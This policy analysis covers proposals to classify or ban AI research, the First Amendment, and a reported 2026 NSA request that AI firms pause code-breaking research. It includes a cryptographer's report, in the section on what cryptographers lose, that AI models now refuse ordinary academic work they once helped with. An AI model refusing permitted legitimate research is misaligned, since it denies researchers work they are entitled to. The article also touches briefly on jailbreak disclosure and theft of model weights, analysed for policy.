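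They cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, arguing that it helped to contain nuclear weapons, though they accept that its success "may be indirect". They compare AI chips to the material in a bomb and better algorithms to nuclear science, which suggests a different policy from the one they discuss. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium probably did more to keep the number of nuclear powers small than keeping the physics secret did. If chips play the same part in AI, controlling them should also do more than hiding algorithms.

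Mark and Scher think American courts would treat the two policies differently. They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, because an algorithm can express an idea to other people. It clearly protects academic research and probably protects research at companies, though perhaps less strongly. A licence for releasing models could therefore be lawful if the procedure were fair. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court said a fair procedure requires the censor to decide quickly, a court to review the decision promptly, and the government to prove its case.

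A ban on publishing research would face a much harder legal test. Mark and Scher call it a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm to public safety. They conclude that this test is the largest obstacle to classifying AI research, while slow agency rulemaking is the largest obstacle to licensing models. Either policy would need a new law, because courts expect Congress to approve decisions of such economic and political importance.

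They seem right about the obstacle, and may even understate it. Suppose a university group finds a way to train a model with half the usual computing power. A reader would have to understand the paper, obtain thousands of chips, train a dangerous model, and misuse it or lose control of it before anyone was harmed. Each step takes time, and somebody could intervene at several of them. Judge Warren blocked an article about a hydrogen bomb under a statute written for that purpose, and even his ruling binds no other court. The government would have a better chance of blocking a paper that contained a working attack on a power grid.

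### A treaty that would ban the research

Another proposal would forbid some AI research as well as its publication. It is Article VIII of a draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They believe that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone, and they cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for controlling research.

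The draft treaty restricts five kinds of work:

- better methods for creating the most capable models, if they improve the models or make AI more efficient;
- ways to train models across scattered or ordinary consumer computers;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- better chip designs.

A new international agency would sort all such work into "controlled" and "banned" research. Governments would monitor controlled research and show it to the agency. They would prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. The agency could change the definitions as the technology changed.

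Classification lets the government's own laboratories keep using a discovery, which gives rivals a strong reason to look for it. The treaty avoids this weakness because everyone is supposed to stop. But the agency would need to know what thousands of researchers were doing, and much AI research requires only a computer and an idea. The broad definitions could also restrict safety work. For example, the third category would include research on replacing machine learning with a method that people could understand better.

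### What secrecy would gain and lose

The case for keeping AI research secret is strongest when a rival is short of chips. If a new method halves the computing power that a model needs, a laboratory with 50,000 chips can do what previously took 100,000. Publishing the method would then partly offset American controls on chip exports. It might also allow a smaller, less careful group to build a dangerous model.

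It is harder to say how long a secret would last. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but kept most of its training method secret. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published an account of its training method. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas.

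OpenAI revealed part of the secret by selling the product, because anyone could see that long reasoning worked. In Bostrom's terms, it released the idea and withheld the data. A government could hide the idea for longer by also banning the product, but the country would then lose much of the benefit of the discovery. This tradeoff is probably the main difference from warhead design, which a country can use without selling a product to the public.

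An American classification law would also not bind researchers in other countries. Chinese companies publish their methods and release models that anyone can download. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on the main website for sharing models, and that Singapore is building its national programme on them. Under such a law, American scientists could read Chinese papers but might not be allowed to publish their own in response. American software companies objected to encryption controls on similar grounds in the 1990s.

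Foreign researchers working in the United States would be among the first to lose access. The America First Policy Institute says they make up more than half of the researchers at top AI companies, which it considers an espionage concern. It adds that as many as half of all the researchers may be "unvetted Chinese nationals". That would mean relatively few come from India, Europe or other foreign countries, and the figure may be much too high. Some risk of espionage is real, but companies can vet people with access to their most sensitive work. Classification would exclude even more people than Lutnick's letter did, because a security clearance normally requires citizenship, while export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens. Eight people wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and six of them were born outside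 the United States.

Classification would hamper safety research, which is hard to separate from other AI research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, partly to make them do what people want. The technique later helped to turn language models into useful products such as ChatGPT. A classification office could reasonably have called it a capability advance, and outside safety researchers might then have had to work without it. Publication also helped companies race ahead, as supporters of classification can point out, but if the companies had developed the technique in secret, the race might have continued with fewer people able to criticise it.

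A secret regime would also give more power to the few people inside it. RUSI warns that each company now negotiates with Washington on its own, and that being a trusted partner can bring contracts and an advantage over competitors. If research were secret as well, a company that criticised the government could lose access to results its rivals used. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models when it received the June letter. Nobody outside the government can read the record and rule out that officials acted out of spite, though the dispute does not show that they did.

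### What a classification scheme could hold

"AI secrets" covers several things that differ greatly in how many people need them and how easily they escape.

**Weights** are the easiest to keep secret, because customers can use a model without having them and companies already guard them for commercial reasons. They are also slow to copy. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second, long enough for somebody to notice. In 2024 RAND researchers described 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, and judged that companies could not yet stop the most capable states without government help, so there is a good case for stronger security. Classification would suit a model commissioned by the government for its own use. It would be awkward for a commercial model, because staff who handled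 the weights would need clearances and the computers would have to meet the rules for secret systems. A security requirement or an export licence for the weights would give much the same protection with less disruption, though neither could recall weights already released.

**A training method** is much harder to keep secret. Its central idea may fit in a sentence, many engineers have to know it, and they change jobs. The details stay secret longer: which data to use, in what proportions, and which expensive experiments failed. As with nuclear weapons, learning these details saves a rival time even after the main idea is public. Companies already protect them as trade secrets. A government could perhaps classify methods developed under its own contracts, but a general ban on publishing such research would face both problems already described, rediscovery and the First Amendment.

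A dangerous capability can stay secret for a while if the model is unreleased. The 30-day window is meant to give officials and the developer time to repair software that the model has learned to attack. The government could also classify its own test questions and detailed results, since it produces them. After release, it is very hard to hide from users the general fact that a model can do something, but specific attacks are still worth withholding until engineers have fixed the flaws they exploit. Trump's order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs, which will work only if the people who maintain the software can receive the details even if they lack clearances.

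A safety finding is usually the worst candidate for classification, because it helps most when many developers know about it. A jailbreak is a brief exception, because publishing it before a fix exists would help attackers. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they unlock beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. A similar score could help a developer decide how long to keep the details private. But the people repairing the model need those details immediately. In June the government told Anthropic that Fable was dangerous, gave it no written details of the problem, and barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the model they were supposed to fix.

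## AI code-breaking research in 2026: the NSA's request for a pause

In the second half of 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, including encryption that people use every day. Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government about the most serious ones before telling the public. According to press reports based on unnamed sources, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies and Google to stop looking for more, and they did. No public law required them to agree.

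### What the models found

Secure connections on the internet usually begin with public-key encryption, such as RSA, whose security depends on large numbers being hard to factor. Many newer systems instead use elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a computer jumps from point to point on a curve a secret number of times. Anyone can see the first and last points, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to work out the number of jumps.

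A large quantum computer, a machine that calculates using the physics of very small particles, could break both. Nobody is known to have built one big enough, but NIST, the American standards agency, has already chosen "post-quantum" replacements. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

The findings that became public in 2026 concerned different kinds of encryption:

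| Date | Finding | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum signature method, and on a shortened version of AES, a very common cipher | A full account |
| 30 November | A quantum attack on some of the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Research papers |
| 2 and 5 December | Weaknesses in encryption now in use | Only that they exist |

Anthropic published the first two sets itself. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the July attacks affected no system in real use. The lattice attack is also far from practical. Shafi Goldwasser judged in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that threatening today's systems would take quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions". She shared the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the foundations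 of cryptography.

The companies have kept the third set secret. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

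In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) linked the government's warning to the lattice papers, but the companies and Goldwasser all say the secret findings are separate. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to do, because if the warning had been about lattices, the government would have been urging people to move to the systems that were in trouble.

### From the summer to 8 December

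VandeHei reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were improving much faster than expected at the mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause.

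Reuters gave more detail on 6 December in a story that Geo News also ran, as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people said all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. Google's work had more or less stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied.

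The public first heard about the secret findings on 2 December, when the NSA advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other government offices, it added that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed there was an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat. Late that night eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible.

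After the companies' statement of 5 December, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised their cooperation with the government. The reports by VandeHei and Reuters appeared the next day. On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies targeting their technology and staff.

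The findings, the report to the government and the public warnings are on record. The companies also acknowledge consulting officials closely on what to disclose and when, but their statement does not mention a pause. The request, its dates and the rules the NSA is said to be considering are attributed only to unnamed sources. Several news organisations reported the request, which makes it fairly credible, though some of them may have spoken to the same people.

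In the passages of its reply that Reuters quoted, the NSA neither confirmed nor denied that it had asked for a pause. Those passages are consistent with such a request, since an official could believe that stopping one line of research does not slow technology in general. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to confirming the reports. He said on a podcast released on 6 December that the government had "correctly" decided that it should control how such work is done and who sees the results.

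### Why the usual way of disclosing flaws works badly here

Security researchers normally handle a dangerous flaw through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds it tells the product's maker privately, and they agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The maker sends customers a fix, and then the finder publishes the details. The deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the problem. Publication lets other people check the fix and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

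This works well when one company can fix the fault. If a browser stores passwords carelessly, its maker can change the code and update most copies within weeks. But a weakness in an encryption method's mathematics cannot be patched, so users have to replace the whole method in browsers, bank systems, cars and satellites. Some of that equipment cannot be updated. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can safely drop the old one.

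Earlier in 2026 an executive order gave federal agencies until 2030, instead of 2035, to make this change. Google aims for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their most critical systems sooner. Keeping a secret for 90 days would protect almost none of these users, and protecting them all would mean keeping it for years.

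Replacing the encryption method also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. If a government recorded a diplomat's messages in 2025 and learns to break the encryption in 2028, it can read them even if the diplomat has since switched to a new method.

Finally, attackers can learn from a warning that there is something to find. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and could not share the details, but he advised people to assume the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). By 7 December the *New York Times* had identified elliptic curves as an area of concern. Something similar happened in 2008, when Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that turns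 web addresses into numbers. Software makers prepared a joint repair in secret. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details of the flaw for a month after the repair's release, but one of them guessed correctly in under two weeks.

With less information, though, defenders can't tell how urgent the problem is. Prince called it "a big deal", while British officials advised most users to take a measured approach. A hospital's computer manager has to choose between these views without seeing any evidence. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian said in Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) that the government should give much clearer information.

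Publishing a mathematical weakness early has sometimes worked well. In 2005 Chinese researchers announced a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a method that browsers used to check the identity of websites. Nobody carried out a full attack in public until 2017, and by then browser makers were already abandoning SHA-1. They had about twelve years' notice because the attack at first needed more computing power than almost anyone had. VandeHei's account suggests that using the secret findings of 2026 may also take a great deal of computing power. If it takes much less, publishing them would be reckless.

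### What the NSA is considering, and by what power

Reuters' sources described three proposals, which the NSA had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. And the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

Reuters could not establish whether the government intended these as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computer systems, but it has no evident power to order a private company to stop mathematical research.

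Security clearances normally come with access to classified information or a government contract. Officials may classify cryptology, but a company's own discovery usually doesn't meet the ownership condition in the president's order. The NSA could instead hire the companies or give their researchers secret material to work with. Any results that revealed those secrets would be classified, and only cleared staff could see them. Either approach would be lawful, but the companies would have to agree.

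Export law offers a cruder method. The Commerce Department already controls products designed to defeat encryption and the technology for developing them, so it might require a company to get a licence before sharing unpublished code-breaking work with foreign employees, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Such a rule would restrict people based on nationality rather than trustworthiness, and it would not apply to Americans working in the United States. It would also have little effect on academics, because the controls exempt published research.

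**Limits on customers** have even less support in law. No obvious statute allows the government to forbid Americans from asking a model for a faster way to factor numbers. A company can forbid it in its terms of use, and the First Amendment does not restrict a private company's own choices, though it might apply if officials coerced the company. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private businesses into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But that case involved political views, and a cryptographer who relied on it would also need evidence of coercion, which would be hard to get because the talks between the NSA and the companies are secret.

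**A first look** would be the easiest to arrange by agreement. American cryptographers voluntarily sent papers to the NSA in the 1980s, and Trump's June order on frontier models invites companies to give the government early access. But the order doesn't cover individual discoveries. To make reporting compulsory, the administration could try using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies. Joe Biden ordered officials in 2023 to use it to make AI developers report their safety tests, but critics doubted that the law allowed this, and Trump revoked the order in 2025. Requiring researchers to get permission before publishing would be a prior restraint.

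The NSA's two jobs, breaking codes and protecting them, also give it a conflict of interest. An agency that learns of a flaw first can exploit it before anyone fixes it. The government has a process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but it has kept some dangerous ones secret. The NSA used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, until hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. In 2017 other attackers used the stolen tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals.

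In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) gives another reason for distrust. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly worked to undermine encryption, including by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the method. Daniel Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies.

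The NSA's behaviour in December was more reassuring. It urged the public to replace the weak systems, sooner than the companies had expected, and so gave up some of its chance to exploit them. This is some evidence that the agency put defence first, at least for a weakness that also threatened American systems and that two companies already knew about.

### How much time a pause could buy

The simplest argument for a pause is that spies can't steal a discovery that hasn't been made. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Even a company with good intentions would have to protect its notes, models and staff from some of the most capable spies in the world.

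Altman thinks encryption should be treated differently from most AI research because it matters so much to national security. He also pointed out that people who design a new encryption method have to look for attacks on it, which may work on older methods too. If so, even purely defensive research can produce something dangerous. But he had a reason to stay on good terms with the government. VandeHei reports, without naming them, that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models.

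Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", he told Reuters. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, agrees that discoveries won't stay inside a few companies or one country. She supports caution about disclosing a dangerous result, but says this is different from slowing the research. Both companies cited her argument in their 5 December statement, even though they had reportedly stopped the work she was defending.

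How much time a pause could gain depends on how far behind competitors are, and estimates vary widely. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some people put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter expects downloadable Chinese models to make the same discoveries six to nine months after American models would have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, thinks the gap would be closer to 12 months. Two months would use up two-thirds of a 90-day lead but only a sixth of a 12-month one.

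These figures are guesses about AI models in general. A country might be further ahead or behind in code-breaking, and its intelligence agency may have found the same weakness without AI and kept it secret. Britain's GCHQ, for example, kept its own invention of public-key encryption secret for more than twenty years.

Even on the most generous of these estimates, a pause would be too short for most users. A one-year pause would give Anthropic and OpenAI enough time to move their own systems, but it would end at least two years before the federal deadline. During the pause, defenders would not learn which other methods were weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that the government should decide but warns that general progress in AI will keep making encryption easier to break, whether or not anyone tests for it. If the companies later resumed the work with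 much stronger models, they might break many systems at once.

A short pause to assess a known weakness and warn the people most at risk seems reasonable. An indefinite pause is much harder to defend unless the government also slows AI progress in general or persuades other countries to stop too, and the reported proposals included neither step.

### What cryptographers lose

On 8 December Anthropic banned customers from using its Claude models to develop new or better ways to break widely used encryption, or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The ban took effect immediately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*. It applies to everyone, including security professionals the company has already vetted. Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption software.

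Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* acknowledges that the company's filters may also block legitimate work, such as designing new encryption and some research in number theory and complexity theory. The company expects the filters to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Claude Opus, one of its main models. But very few people do this research. If cryptographers account for one session in 20,000, or 0.005%, the filters could block all of their sessions and the company's figure would still be correct.

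The ban also covers attacks on post-quantum methods, which governments and companies are telling everyone to adopt quickly. People trust an encryption method mainly because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Outside researchers have now lost one of the best tools for finding weaknesses, just when they have more reason to look because of Anthropic's own lattice papers. After that work, the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run.

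Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, calls the restrictions a potential catastrophe for public research. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), he reports that AI models are refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work that the models would have done a few weeks earlier. He expects the first effects to look trivial, with professors going back to pen and paper. Later, he thinks, some American cryptographers will move to Europe, others will join AI companies and do work that is secret in practice, and talented students will choose other countries. He also suspects that large companies will negotiate exceptions that small firms and independent researchers won't get.

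The predictions about emigration are speculative, and whether they come true depends largely on how good the models available elsewhere become. But his central complaint is well founded, and the First Amendment does little to address it. In the 1970s, Martin Hellman could give his talks despite the NSA's worries about his papers. A cryptographer in 2026 can still publish her results, but a company can cut off her access to the AI model she would have used to get them.

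One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to read their own work once it was classified. Because clearances normally go only to citizens, the AI companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or assign the most important research to Americans. Without exemptions, the government would exclude some of the people who found a weakness and so understand it best.

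The critics mostly propose keeping the research open and controlling the release of dangerous results. Goldwasser wants AI companies and security agencies to work more closely with academic cryptographers, who could help judge a finding before it becomes public. Somebody would have to choose the academics and decide what they may tell their colleagues. Anthropic could also let vetted cryptographers past its filters, as it already lets approved organisations use Mythos to defend software.

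Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, suggested a much tighter arrangement on the day Anthropic announced its ban: governments might reserve some dangerous AI abilities, including breaking encryption, for their own institutions and national laboratories.
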